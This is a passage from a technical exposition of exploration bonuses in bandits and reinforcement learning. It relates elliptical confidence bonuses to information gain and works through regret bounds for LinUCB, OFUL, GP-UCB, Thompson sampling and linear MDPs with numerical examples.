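and the term after the plus sign is the elliptical bonus. Since the posterior standard deviation of the action's value is σ√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), the bonus amounts to β/σ standard deviations.

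*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used this rule to choose which news story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. Its algorithm, LinUCB, sets λ = 1 and in its basic form fits a separate θ for each article. The features describe the user and the article, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. On a log of more than 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features, and the advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

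The same paper derives the entropy reduction ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) and describes the rule as a trade-off between estimated payoff and "model uncertainty reduction". This description is loose, because the bonus is an increasing function of the reduction, not the reduction itself.

### What β has to cover

A bonus of this form is a valid confidence width only if β is large enough. Substituting yᵢ = θᵀφᵢ + εᵢ into the formula for θ̂ shows where the error comes from:

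θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹ Σᵢ εᵢφᵢ − λV⁻¹θ.

The sum over εᵢ is accumulated noise, and the term with λ is the bias from pulling the estimate towards zero. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, prove that the true θ stays inside the ellipsoid in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = R √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V / λᵈ) ) + √λ S.

Here R bounds the scale of the noise (σ if the noise is Gaussian) and S bounds the length of θ. The term with R accounts for the noise, and √λ S accounts for the bias. The logarithm of the determinant ratio is twice the total information that the Gaussian model assigns to the data so far, so β increases slowly as the agent learns. The OFUL algorithm chooses the action and the θ in the ellipsoid that together predict the highest reward, which is the same as choosing the action with the highest estimate plus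 bonus.

The theorem does not assume a prior, and the noise need not be Gaussian as long as its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The ellipsoid can therefore be valid in problems where ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) is not the exact mutual information.

The determinant term is there because the agent chooses its own data. An agent that sees a run of bad luck from one action may stop taking it, and then the low estimate never gets corrected. LinUCB's multiplier, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), comes from a bound that assumes the rewards are independent once the features are given. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list the LinUCB paper among several that overlooked the dependence of later actions on earlier rewards. For clicks, R is ½, and with λ = S = 1 the multipliers are easy to compare:

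| Multiplier at δ = 0.05, two features | No data | V = diag(1000, 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB: 1 + ½√(2 ln(2/δ)) | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| OFUL: 1 + ½√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det V) | 2.22 | 3.23 |

The correction is small at this scale, and many users tune the multiplier anyway. Li and colleagues warn that even their smaller value may be too conservative for some applications.

Earlier bounds that allowed for the dependence were far wider. One from 2008 gives a multiplier of R√(128 d ln t ln(t²/δ)) after t rounds, which is about 202R with two features, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.0001. For the same values, OFUL's multiplier is at most about 5.7R + 1 if λ = S = 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1. In a simulated bandit with two features, OFUL had much lower regret than the algorithm that used the older bound.

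The agent can also use the determinant to decide when to recompute θ. A variant of OFUL keeps the same θ until det V has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update, which is when the agent has gained ½ ln(1 + C) nats of information. In the same simulation, this variant had similar regret and used about 350 times less computation.

### One bonus as a function of the other

Both formulas contain φᵀV⁻¹φ, which the information formula gives as exp(2I) − 1. Substituting this into the elliptical bonus gives

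β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) = β√(exp(2I) − 1).

When I is small, exp(2I) − 1 is close to 2I, so the bonus is close to β√(2I). This approximation is always too low, by about 2% at I = 0.05 and about 17% at I = 0.35.

Geometrically, the bonus is a width and the information is a change in volume. For a φ of length 1, β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) is half the length of the shadow that the ellipsoid casts on a line in the direction of φ. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to βᵈ/√(det V), so if β stays fixed, one observation of φ multiplies the volume by

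1/√(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) = e^(−I).

Experimental designers use both quantities. In Sadeghi and colleagues' list of criteria, a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the ellipsoid, and so maximises the total information about θ. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance among the candidate points, and so also minimises the largest elliptical bonus.

### Counts as a special case

Suppose the actions have nothing in common. Each then gets a one-hot feature vector, with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Every observation of an action adds 1 to its entry on the diagonal of V, so after n observations that entry is λ + n and the bonus is

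β/√(λ + n).

This is a count bonus. MBIE-EB, an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, is one of the methods for MDPs that Caron and colleagues describe as adding β/√n for a state-action pair with n visits. The expected information gain for the same action is ½ ln(1 + 1/(λ + n)), which fades much faster:

| Earlier observations (λ = 1) | Count bonus at β = 1 | Expected information gain (nats) |
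|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.347 |
| 9 | 0.316 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| 999 | 0.032 | 0.0005 |

From the second row to the last, the bonus falls by a factor of 10 and the information by a factor of about 95.

Some methods leave out the square root. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) uses φᵀV⁻¹φ, with V built only from the current episode. With one-hot features, this bonus is roughly 1/n. Since φᵀV⁻¹φ = exp(2I) − 1, the bonus is about twice the information gain when I is small, even though it looks like an uncertainty bonus.

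A single ellipsoid is also wider than necessary when the actions are unrelated, because its β includes what the agent has learned about all of them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead treat each action as a separate problem with one feature. The width for an action then depends on how many times the agent has taken it, δ and the number of actions, and does not grow when the agent takes other actions.

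### An example with two directions

Let λ = σ = 1, and suppose the agent has taken the action (1, 0) nine times and nothing else. Then V = diag(10, 1). At β = 1, the confidence ellipse has half-axes of 0.316 along the well-measured direction and 1 along the other. Three actions are available, including the diagonal unit vector (0.707, 0.707):

| Action | φᵀV⁻¹φ | Elliptical bonus | Expected information gain (nats) | Area of the ellipse afterwards |
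|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.048 | 95% |
| Diagonal | 0.55 | 0.742 | 0.219 | 80% |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 71% |

The agent has never taken the diagonal action, but that action has a smaller bonus than (0, 1) because one of the two parameters that determine its value is already well known. A count bonus that treated the three actions as unrelated would give the diagonal action and (0, 1) the same bonus.

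The bonus measures how unsure the agent is of an action's value, but taking that action is not always the best way to learn it. Taking the diagonal action once lowers its bonus from 0.742 to 0.596. Taking (0, 1) once instead lowers the diagonal's bonus to 0.548, because that observation measures the component of θ that causes most of the uncertainty without mixing in the other. An observation of (0, 1) provides 0.303 nats of information about the diagonal action's value, compared with 0.219 from an observation of the diagonal itself.

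### The same ranking but different choices

Both β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) and ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) increase with φᵀV⁻¹φ, so they rank single actions in the same order if the noise is the same for every action. An agent whose only goal is to learn θ can use either. For this reason, one baseline in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds the reward query with the largest information gain by picking the one whose answer has the largest predictive variance, without computing the gain itself.

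The equivalence also holds for Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, show that the point with the highest expected information gain is the one with the largest posterior standard deviation. They also note that always choosing this point is wasteful for an agent that wants reward, because it reduces uncertainty everywhere and not just where the function might be high. The rule ignores observed rewards, so in the example with two directions, an agent following it would take (0, 1) for the next nine rounds, however low the rewards were. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated reward.

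Once a bonus competes with estimated reward, its size matters as well as its order. Suppose that the nine observations of (1, 0) put its estimated reward at 0.45. The estimate for (0, 1) is still the prior mean of zero, and the diagonal's is 0.707 × 0.45 = 0.32. To compare the two bonuses fairly, multiply the information gain by 2.89, so that both give (0, 1) a bonus of exactly 1:

| Action | Estimated reward | Estimate plus elliptical bonus | Estimate plus scaled information |
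|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Diagonal | 0.32 | **1.06** | 0.95 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

The agent chooses the diagonal under the elliptical bonus and (0, 1) under the information bonus. A different scale would change this result, but no fixed scale makes the bonuses agree everywhere. The elliptical bonus is 2.9 times the information gain for (0, 1), 3.4 times for the diagonal and 6.6 times for (1, 0), and the ratio keeps rising as an action becomes more familiar. The bonuses also diverge when the agent is extremely unsure. If φᵀV⁻¹φ is 100, the elliptical bonus at β = 1 is 10, while the information gain is 2.3 nats.

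Information gain and an uncertainty bonus can even rank actions differently if some actions are noisier than others. If an action's value has posterior variance s² and its noise has variance ρ², the information gain is ½ ln(1 + s²/ρ²), while an uncertainty bonus is proportional to s. For example, an action with s = 1 and ρ = 5 has twice the uncertainty bonus of one with s = ρ = 0.5, but its information gain is 0.02 nats, compared with 0.347 for the other. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) gives a simpler case, in which every action has a quiet and a noisy version with the same expected reward. Information gain is higher for the quiet version, but a standard rule based on upper confidence bounds does not distinguish between the two.

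The bonus and the information gain still differ after V is adjusted for noise. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) divides each past feature vector by an estimate of its noise level, so that less noisy observations get more weight. This makes the estimates more accurate, but the bonus for the next action still uses the undivided φ, because the error in a value estimate does not depend on the noise in the next measurement. The information gain does depend on that noise, so it uses φ divided by the noise level of the next measurement.

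Information gain and an uncertainty bonus can also rank options differently when an observation has several dimensions. When an agent learns how its environment moves, each observation is a whole next state, and the agent has a separate uncertainty sⱼ about each coordinate. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus proportional to the length of this vector of uncertainties, √(Σⱼ sⱼ²). *MaxInfoRL* (2024) rewards information gain, using an upper bound on it in practice. If the coordinates have independent Gaussian models and noise of variance 1, the information gain is ½ Σⱼ ln(1 + sⱼ²). Uncertainties of (1.6, 0) have a length of 1.6 and give an information gain of 0.63 nats, while uncertainties of (1, 1) have a length of 1.41 and give 0.69 nats. The logarithm gives diminishing returns within each coordinate, so information gain favours uncertainty spread over many coordinates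 more than the length does.

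## Adding up the bonuses: why total information limits total regret

An optimistic agent takes a bad action only when a large bonus makes that action look good. In the linear-Gaussian case, an action with a large bonus is also informative, so the agent learns something about θ whenever it incurs large regret. The agent has a limited amount to learn about θ, and this limits its total regret.

### The sum of the gains

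Let φ_t be the feature vector of the action in round t and V_t the matrix after that round, so that V₀ = λ Id and V_t = V_{t−1} + φ_tφ_tᵀ. Write u_t = φ_tᵀV_{t−1}⁻¹φ_t for the squared elliptical bonus at β = 1. The expected gain from round t is ½ ln(1 + u_t), and 1 + u_t is the ratio det V_t / det V_{t−1}. When the gains are added up, all the determinants between the first and the last cancel:

I_T = Σₜ ½ ln(1 + u_t) = ½ ln(det V_T / det V₀).

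This is the chain rule for the linear-Gaussian case. The order of the actions affects how much information each one gives, but not the total. In the earlier example with V = diag(10, 1), the diagonal action followed by (0, 1) gives 0.219 and then 0.259 nats. The reverse order gives 0.347 and then 0.131 nats. The total is 0.478 nats in either order.

The total grows slowly. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the eigenvalues of V_T add up to at most dλ + T, and their product is largest when they are all equal. Therefore

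I_T ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + T/(dλ)).

With two features and λ = 1, an agent can gain at most 6.2 nats in 1,000 rounds and 13.1 in a million.

### The elliptical potential lemma

Regret depends on the bonuses themselves, so the proof has to convert a limit on information into a limit on bonuses. The elliptical potential lemma does this. If λ ≥ 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1, then

Σₜ u_t ≤ 2 ln(det V_T / det V₀) = 4 I_T.

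The two conditions ensure that u_t is at most 1. For u between 0 and 1, u ≤ 2 ln(1 + u), because the two sides are equal at zero and the right side has slope 2/(1 + u), which is at least 1. Summing this inequality over all rounds gives the lemma. Since ln(1 + u) ≤ u, the squared bonuses also add up to at least 2 I_T, so their sum is between two and four times the total information.

Suppose the agent takes the same action ten times, with a feature vector of length 1 and λ = 1. The squared bonuses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which add up to 2.93. The determinant grows from 1 to 11, so the log-determinant ratio is ln 11 = 2.40. The agent has gained 1.20 nats of information, and the lemma's bound on the sum of squared bonuses is 4.80.

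### The regret bound

Suppose the confidence ellipsoid contains the true θ in every round, and let β be the largest multiplier the agent uses. The chosen action has the highest optimistic value, which is at least the true value of the best action. It is also at most 2β√u_t above the chosen action's own true value, because the estimate can be too high by one bonus and the agent adds another. The rest follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the lemma:

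R_T ≤ 2β Σₜ √u_t  (optimism)

≤ 2β √(T Σₜ u_t)  (Cauchy–Schwarz)

≤ 4β √(T I_T)  (elliptical potential lemma).

The √T comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. If the squares of T numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of the numbers is largest when they are all equal. Real bonuses start large and shrink, so their sum is below this limit, but only slightly. In the example with ten observations, the bonuses add up to 5.02 and the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is 5.41.

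Only the optimism step depends on how the agent chooses its actions. The other two hold for any sequence of actions, including one that an adversary picks.

For OFUL, β grows roughly as √(d ln T), so the regret grows as d√T up to logarithmic factors. The bound is loose for short runs. The table uses the earlier settings for clicks: two features, noise scale R = ½, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Rounds | Most information (nats) | β | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
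|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 3.15 | 992 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 10.8 | 3.63 | 15,100 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 15.4 | 4.03 | 200,000 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that never got a click would lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is nearly useless after 1,000 rounds, but it does show how regret grows.

### Burn-in: the price of a vague prior

The lemma fails if λ is small, meaning the prior is vague. With λ = 0.01, the first observation of a unit vector has a squared bonus of 100, while 2 ln 101 is only 9.2. The usual fix is to replace the factor of 2 with a larger one, here 100/ln 101 ≈ 21.7. This larger factor then applies to every round, although only the first few have such large bonuses.

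Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, prove a lemma that charges for the large bonuses separately. For any positive definite V₀ and feature vectors no longer than 1,

Σₜ √u_t ≤ √(2T ln(det V_T / det V₀)) + 3 [Tr(V₀^(−1/2)) − Tr(V_T^(−1/2))],

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The proof splits the rounds according to whether u_t exceeds 2. Up to 2, the inequality u ≤ 2 ln(1 + u) still holds, so the information pays for the bonus as before. Above 2, the bonus is at most three times the fall in Tr(V^(−1/2)), which is the sum of the half-axes of the confidence ellipsoid at β = 1. The logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume barely registers the collapse of one very long axis, but the sum of the lengths falls by nearly the whole length of that axis.

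With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 observations in one direction, the bonuses add up to about 209, including 10 from the first. The repaired lemma bounds this sum by 1,730. The new lemma bounds it by 556, and only 30 of that comes from the prior.

Zhu and colleagues use the lemma to analyse Thompson sampling, which draws a random θ from the posterior in each round and takes the action that would be best if that θ were the true one. Thompson sampling has no bonus to make it optimistic, so the proof instead uses the fact that the sampled θ and the true θ have the same distribution given the history. This means that the reward the sampled θ predicts for the chosen action equals, on average, the true expected reward of the best action. The expected regret in a round is therefore the expected difference between the chosen action's reward under the sampled θ and under the true θ, which the Cauchy–Schwarz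 inequality limits to a multiple of √u_t.

If the prior covariance is Σ₀ and no action is longer than r, the Bayesian regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

σd√T + dr√(Tr Σ₀).

The term without T is the burn-in, the regret incurred while reducing a vague prior to the scale of the noise. The closest earlier bound, from Kalkanli and Özgür (2020), is of order d√(T(σ² + r² Tr Σ₀)), so the vagueness of the prior multiplies the regret bound for every round. Suppose there are ten features, r = σ = 1, and each component of θ has a prior standard deviation of 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound after 100,000 rounds is 316 + 3,162, or about 3,500, and the older one is about 100,000.

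No algorithm can avoid the burn-in. If the actions include every vector of length r and each component of θ has prior standard deviation S, Zhu and colleagues prove that every policy's regret is at least a constant times Sr√d · min(T, d). Each reward gives information about only one direction, so during the first d rounds some directions keep all their prior uncertainty, and the agent cannot aim its action along θ. After d rounds, this lower bound matches the burn-in term apart from logarithms. Both the upper and lower bounds average over the prior, so they assume the prior is right.

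### From features to functions

Many problems have no short list of features. An engineer tuning a machine may know only that similar settings give similar results. A Gaussian process expresses this with a kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The total information from observations at x₁, …, x_T is

I_T = ½ ln det(Id + K/σ²),

where K is the T-by-T matrix of kernel values between the observed points. If the function is linear in d features, this equals the earlier formula, by a standard determinant identity. But here the size of the matrix depends on the number of observations instead of the number of features, so the formula still applies when there are infinitely many features.

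The agent cannot know in advance which points it will choose, so Srinivas and colleagues define the maximum information gain γ_T as the largest value of I_T over all choices of T points. Finding the best set of points is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But an agent that chooses the point with the largest posterior variance each time always gains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum, because a point adds less information when the agent has already observed others.

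In their algorithm, GP-UCB, let β_t be the number of posterior standard deviations in the bonus in round t. Suppose that the function is a draw from the Gaussian process, that it has a finite set D of points and that its prior variance is at most 1 everywhere. With

β_t = √(2 ln(|D| t²π²/(6δ))),

the regret satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every T,

R_T ≤ β_T √(8Tγ_T / ln(1 + 1/σ²)).

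The proof has the same three steps. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) derives the multiplier from a union bound, which divides the permitted failure probability δ among all points and all rounds. With 1,000 points, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about seven standard deviations. It does not depend on γ_T, because the posterior is exactly right no matter how the agent chose its data.

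### How fast the maximum information gain grows

The bound is useful only if γ_T grows more slowly than T, and its growth rate depends on how smooth the kernel makes the function. The squared-exponential kernel produces functions with infinitely many derivatives. The Matérn kernel produces rougher functions when its parameter ν is smaller. A rough function can vary unpredictably within every small region, so more observations remain informative.

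Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, calculate how fast γ_T grows by splitting the kernel into infinitely many features with decreasing weights. The first D features form an ordinary linear problem, which can yield roughly D ln T nats. The others have little variance, so each observation can reveal only a little about them. If the weight of the m-th feature falls as m^(−b), with b greater than 1, these remaining features have a total variance of about D^(1−b), and T observations give information of order T·D^(1−b) about them. The two amounts of information are about equal when D = T^(1/b), so γ_T grows as T^(1/b) up to logarithmic factors. In d dimensions, a Matérn kernel has b = (2ν + d)/d.

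This argument assumes that the features have a common bound on their size. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, point out that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified this assumption for either kernel. They use a grid of points instead. Once the agent knows a Matérn function at about M^d evenly spaced points, the remaining variance anywhere is at most of order M^(−2ν). Balancing M^d against T·M^(−2ν) again gives T^(d/(2ν+d)). They also prove matching lower bounds, so the following rates are exact up to constant factors for the two smooth kernels:

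| Kernel | Growth of γ_T |
|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d ln T |
| Squared-exponential | (ln T)^(d+1) / (ln ln T)^d |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | T^(d/(2ν+d)) |

For Matérn kernels, the improvement over the original analysis is large. Srinivas and colleagues had an exponent of d(d + 1)/(2ν + d(d + 1)). With ν = 5/2, the exponents of T are:

| Dimensions | γ_T, original bound | γ_T, exact | √(Tγ_T) | γ_T√T |
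|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

The last column matters when the function is fixed, and possibly the worst possible one, rather than drawn at random from the Gaussian process. The usual assumption is a limit on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a measure of size that penalises roughness. The known multiplier for that setting grows as √γ_T, as the next section explains, so the regret bound becomes γ_T√T. If the exponent of T in this bound is 1 or more, the bound is uninformative, because regret cannot grow faster than T.

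### Does GP-UCB reach the best possible rate?

For a fixed worst-case function, √(Tγ_T) is close to the best regret any algorithm can achieve. SupKernelUCB (Valko et al., 2013) reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors by dividing its observations into batches, so that the choice of points within a batch does not depend on the noise in that batch. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) proves that, for every continuous, non-constant kernel on a closed and bounded domain, no algorithm can improve on order √(Tγ_T/ln T).

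Their proof places a small peak at a random point of an otherwise low function. The peak's height is about σ√(d_T/T), where d_T counts the directions in which T observations can outweigh the noise. At that height, T observations carry too little information to distinguish the function reliably from zero, so the agent misses the peak in most rounds and incurs a total regret of about σ√(Td_T). Since γ_T is at most about d_T ln T, the bound in terms of γ_T follows. The logarithmic factor is not needed for kernels whose γ_T grows as a power of T, such as the Matérn kernels.

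This leaves a gap of about √γ_T between the standard guarantee for GP-UCB and the best possible rate. The guarantee could be loose, or the algorithm could have more regret than necessary. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) shows that the algorithm can be the cause. For any α between 0 and 1/4, there is a kernel and a sequence of increasingly long runs on which the best possible regret grows as T^(1−α), while GP-UCB with either of two standard multipliers has regret proportional to T.

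The construction has a few ordinary actions and a large "cloud" of unrelated ones, each worth at most a = T^(−α). Ignoring the cloud adds at most aT to the regret. But observing T different cloud actions would yield about Ta²/2 nats, and a multiplier based on γ_T has to allow for this, so it grows as a√T. An untried cloud action has a prior standard deviation of a, so its bonus is about a²√T. When α is below 1/4, this bonus grows without limit even though the action is worth almost nothing. There are always more untried actions in the cloud.

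In a simulation with 16,384 rounds, the best action's reward was 0.25 higher than that of the others. Three versions of GP-UCB had average regrets between 4,072 and 4,084, compared with 4,096 for an agent that never took the best action. An algorithm that considered only two actions, and needed to learn only which of them was better, had a regret of 15.6. This is more an illustration than a fair comparison, because that algorithm was designed to ignore the other actions and was given the size of the gap in advance.

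Xu also separates two roles that information plays in the regret bound. The term under the square root is the information the agent actually gains, I_T, which may be far below the maximum, γ_T. The maximum is needed only to set the multiplier in advance, and the multiplier causes the harm in the cloud example.

Xu's kernel is artificial, and the question remains open for Matérn kernels. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) shows that, for Matérn kernels, regret grows more slowly than T in every dimension if the regularisation, the counterpart of λ, increases with the length of the run. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) identifies a kernel for which no narrower confidence width exists, so researchers cannot close the gap by proving a narrower width for every kernel.

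The regret bound is much better when the function is drawn from the Gaussian process. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves that GP-UCB then has regret of about √T, with no power of γ_T, for the squared-exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with 2ν + d ≤ ν². The proof replaces γ_T with the information that GP-UCB actually gains. As the agent approaches the maximum, its observations cluster and become increasingly redundant. If all T observations were at a single point with prior variance 1, they would yield only ½ ln(1 + T/σ²) nats. In a simulated one-dimensional problem, GP-UCB's information gain followed this curve closely after about 30 rounds.

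The condition on ν is restrictive, since ν = 5/2 satisfies it only in one dimension. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes it to ν > 2 in any dimension. The constants in Iwazaki's bound depend on the particular function drawn, for instance on how far its highest peak rises above the next one, so the bound holds with high probability but does not limit the average regret over all draws. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) shows that without observation noise, GP-UCB's regret is nearly optimal even for a fixed function.

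### Reinforcement learning

In an MDP, a wrong belief about one transition affects the predicted value of everything that follows. Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the agent's model gets the mean of the next state wrong by a distance e, its prediction of later reward is wrong by at most He/(2σ), because the noise makes the predicted and true distributions of the next state overlap. An optimistic agent plans with the most favourable model in its confidence set. Its regret in an episode is then at most a multiple of H/σ times the expected sum of the confidence widths along the path it actually takes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the potential lemma then apply as in a bandit, with γ_T defined over pairs of states and actions.

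Kakade and colleagues analyse an algorithm of this kind, LC³, in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (2020). They assume that the unknown dynamics are linear in a known, possibly infinite, set of features. Their regret bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by information quantities, and does not depend explicitly on the number of features.

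Gaussian noise can push a state arbitrarily far from the origin, where the agent has no data, so γ_T over all possible states might be too large to be useful. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) instead uses γ_T over a region whose radius grows only as √(ln T). For a version of Thompson sampling, this gives regret of order H√((d_s + d_a) γ_T T ln T), where d_s and d_a are the dimensions of the state and the action. If d_s + d_a = 4 and the kernel is Matérn with ν = 5/2, regret grows roughly as T^0.72.

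In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector φ(s, a), with p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′) for some unknown μ. The expected value of any function W(s′) of the next state is then also linear in φ(s, a), so the agent can estimate values by ridge regression without modelling the next state. It can then add the elliptical bonus β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), and the potential lemma limits the sum of these bonuses.

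β is again the difficulty. The regression's target is the agent's own estimate of later value, which comes from the same data, so the confidence width must hold for every value function the agent might have produced. In LSVI-UCB (Jin et al., 2020), β grows as dH up to logarithms, compared with √d for OFUL. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs the same kind of guarantee for kernels, covering all candidate value functions and all H steps. In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026), the widths also grow with γ_T. With fixed regularisation and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the paper's bound goes to zero in up to three dimensions, and it does so in every dimension when the regularisation grows with the data.

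### The eluder dimension

Information gain requires a prior and a noise model. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy introduced a measure of difficulty that requires neither, the eluder dimension of a set of functions F. An action is ε-independent of earlier ones if two functions in F can differ by more than ε on it even though their squared differences on the earlier actions add up to at most ε². Observing the earlier actions may therefore leave the new action's value uncertain by more than ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε shared by the whole sequence. For K unrelated arms whose values can differ by more than ε, it is K.

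For linear functions, information gain limits the eluder dimension. Suppose that θ has length at most S and that two candidate values, differing by a vector Δ, show a new action φ to be ε-independent. Choose λ = ε²/(4S²). Since Δ has length at most 2S, ΔᵀVΔ is at most ε² + 4S²λ = 2ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

ε < |Δᵀφ| ≤ √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) · √2 ε,

so φᵀV⁻¹φ is more than ½. Each independent action therefore yields more than ½ ln 1.5 = 0.203 nats, and a sequence of n such actions is possible only if 0.203n is less than γ_n for that λ. Because γ_n grows only as d ln n, the sequence must end, and its length is at most of order d ln(1/ε) when d is fixed.

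The argument does not depend on the number of features, so it also works for kernels. Huang and colleagues proved in 2021 that information gain and the eluder dimension are equivalent, in a precise sense, for functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The eluder dimension is more general because it is also defined for sets of functions with no linear structure, where det V has no direct counterpart.

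## Why a confidence width needs the square root of information gain

When an agent with Gaussian beliefs has little left to learn, its elliptical bonus is close to β√(2I), where I is the expected information gain. The square root also applies beyond Gaussian beliefs, because information gain behaves like a variance, while the likely error of a value estimate behaves like a standard deviation. If an agent uses raw information gain as its bonus, the bonus shrinks faster than the errors it should cover, and the agent can permanently stop choosing the best action.

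### Information and error in a transition table

An MDP with finitely many states has a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each state-action pair. Suppose m next states are possible after a given pair. Under a Dirichlet belief, the agent keeps a count αₖ for each next state k, equal to a prior amount plus the number of times it has seen that transition. If the counts in the row sum to n, the agent assigns next state k the probability p̄ₖ = αₖ/n.

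Lu and Van Roy give an exact formula for the information that the agent expects from trying the pair once more:

I = Σₖ p̄ₖ [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ln αₖ] − [ψ(n + 1) − ln n].

Here ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number j, ψ(j + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j minus a constant, and the constant cancels.

A short argument shows how fast this falls. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, start from the fact that I is the average KL divergence D(p ‖ p̄) between a row p drawn from the posterior and the agent's prediction. (Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a single objective drives an agent to seek both preferred outcomes and information.) Because ln x ≤ x − 1, this divergence is at most Σₖ (pₖ − p̄ₖ)²/p̄ₖ. Under a Dirichlet belief, (pₖ − p̄ₖ)² averages p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)/(n + 1), so

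I ≤ (m − 1)/(n + 1).

If every count is at least 1, I is also at least (m − 1)/(6n), so information gain falls as 1/n.

The error of a value estimate falls more slowly. Suppose next state k has value vₖ. The posterior variance of the average value Σₖ pₖvₖ is s²/(n + 1), where s² is the variance of vₖ under the agent's prediction, so the standard deviation, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be, falls as 1/√n.

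The coin from the background section is a row with two outcomes. Its uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and 98 tosses, half of them heads, turn this into Beta(50, 50). In the table, a bonus proportional to information gain has a weight of 2.99, which makes it equal to two standard deviations at the start:

| Belief | Information gain (nats) | Standard deviation | Information × 2.99 | The same, in standard deviations |
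|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.193 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 2.0 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.00498 | 0.0498 | 0.0149 | 0.30 |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 0.00005 | 0.0050 | 0.00015 | 0.03 |

Over the first 98 tosses, information gain drops 39-fold but the standard deviation drops only 5.8-fold. A bonus proportional to information gain therefore starts out large relative to the likely error but soon covers almost none of it. A larger weight would only delay this. The variance shrinks roughly in proportion to information gain and stays just below half of it, at 0.0833 against 0.0966 at the start and 0.00248 against 0.00249 after 98 tosses.

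No valid confidence width can shrink as fast as information gain. Let s be the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true transition probabilities. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, once n is large enough, the average of n observed next-state values falls below the true expected value by at least s/(8√n) with probability at least 1/64. A width that fails with probability below 1/64 must therefore sometimes be at least s/(8√n). The result holds for a number of observations fixed in advance, and it requires the next states to differ in value. If they all have the same value, the agent makes no error in value however little it knows about the transitions, but it can still gain information about them.

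### A bonus that fades too fast

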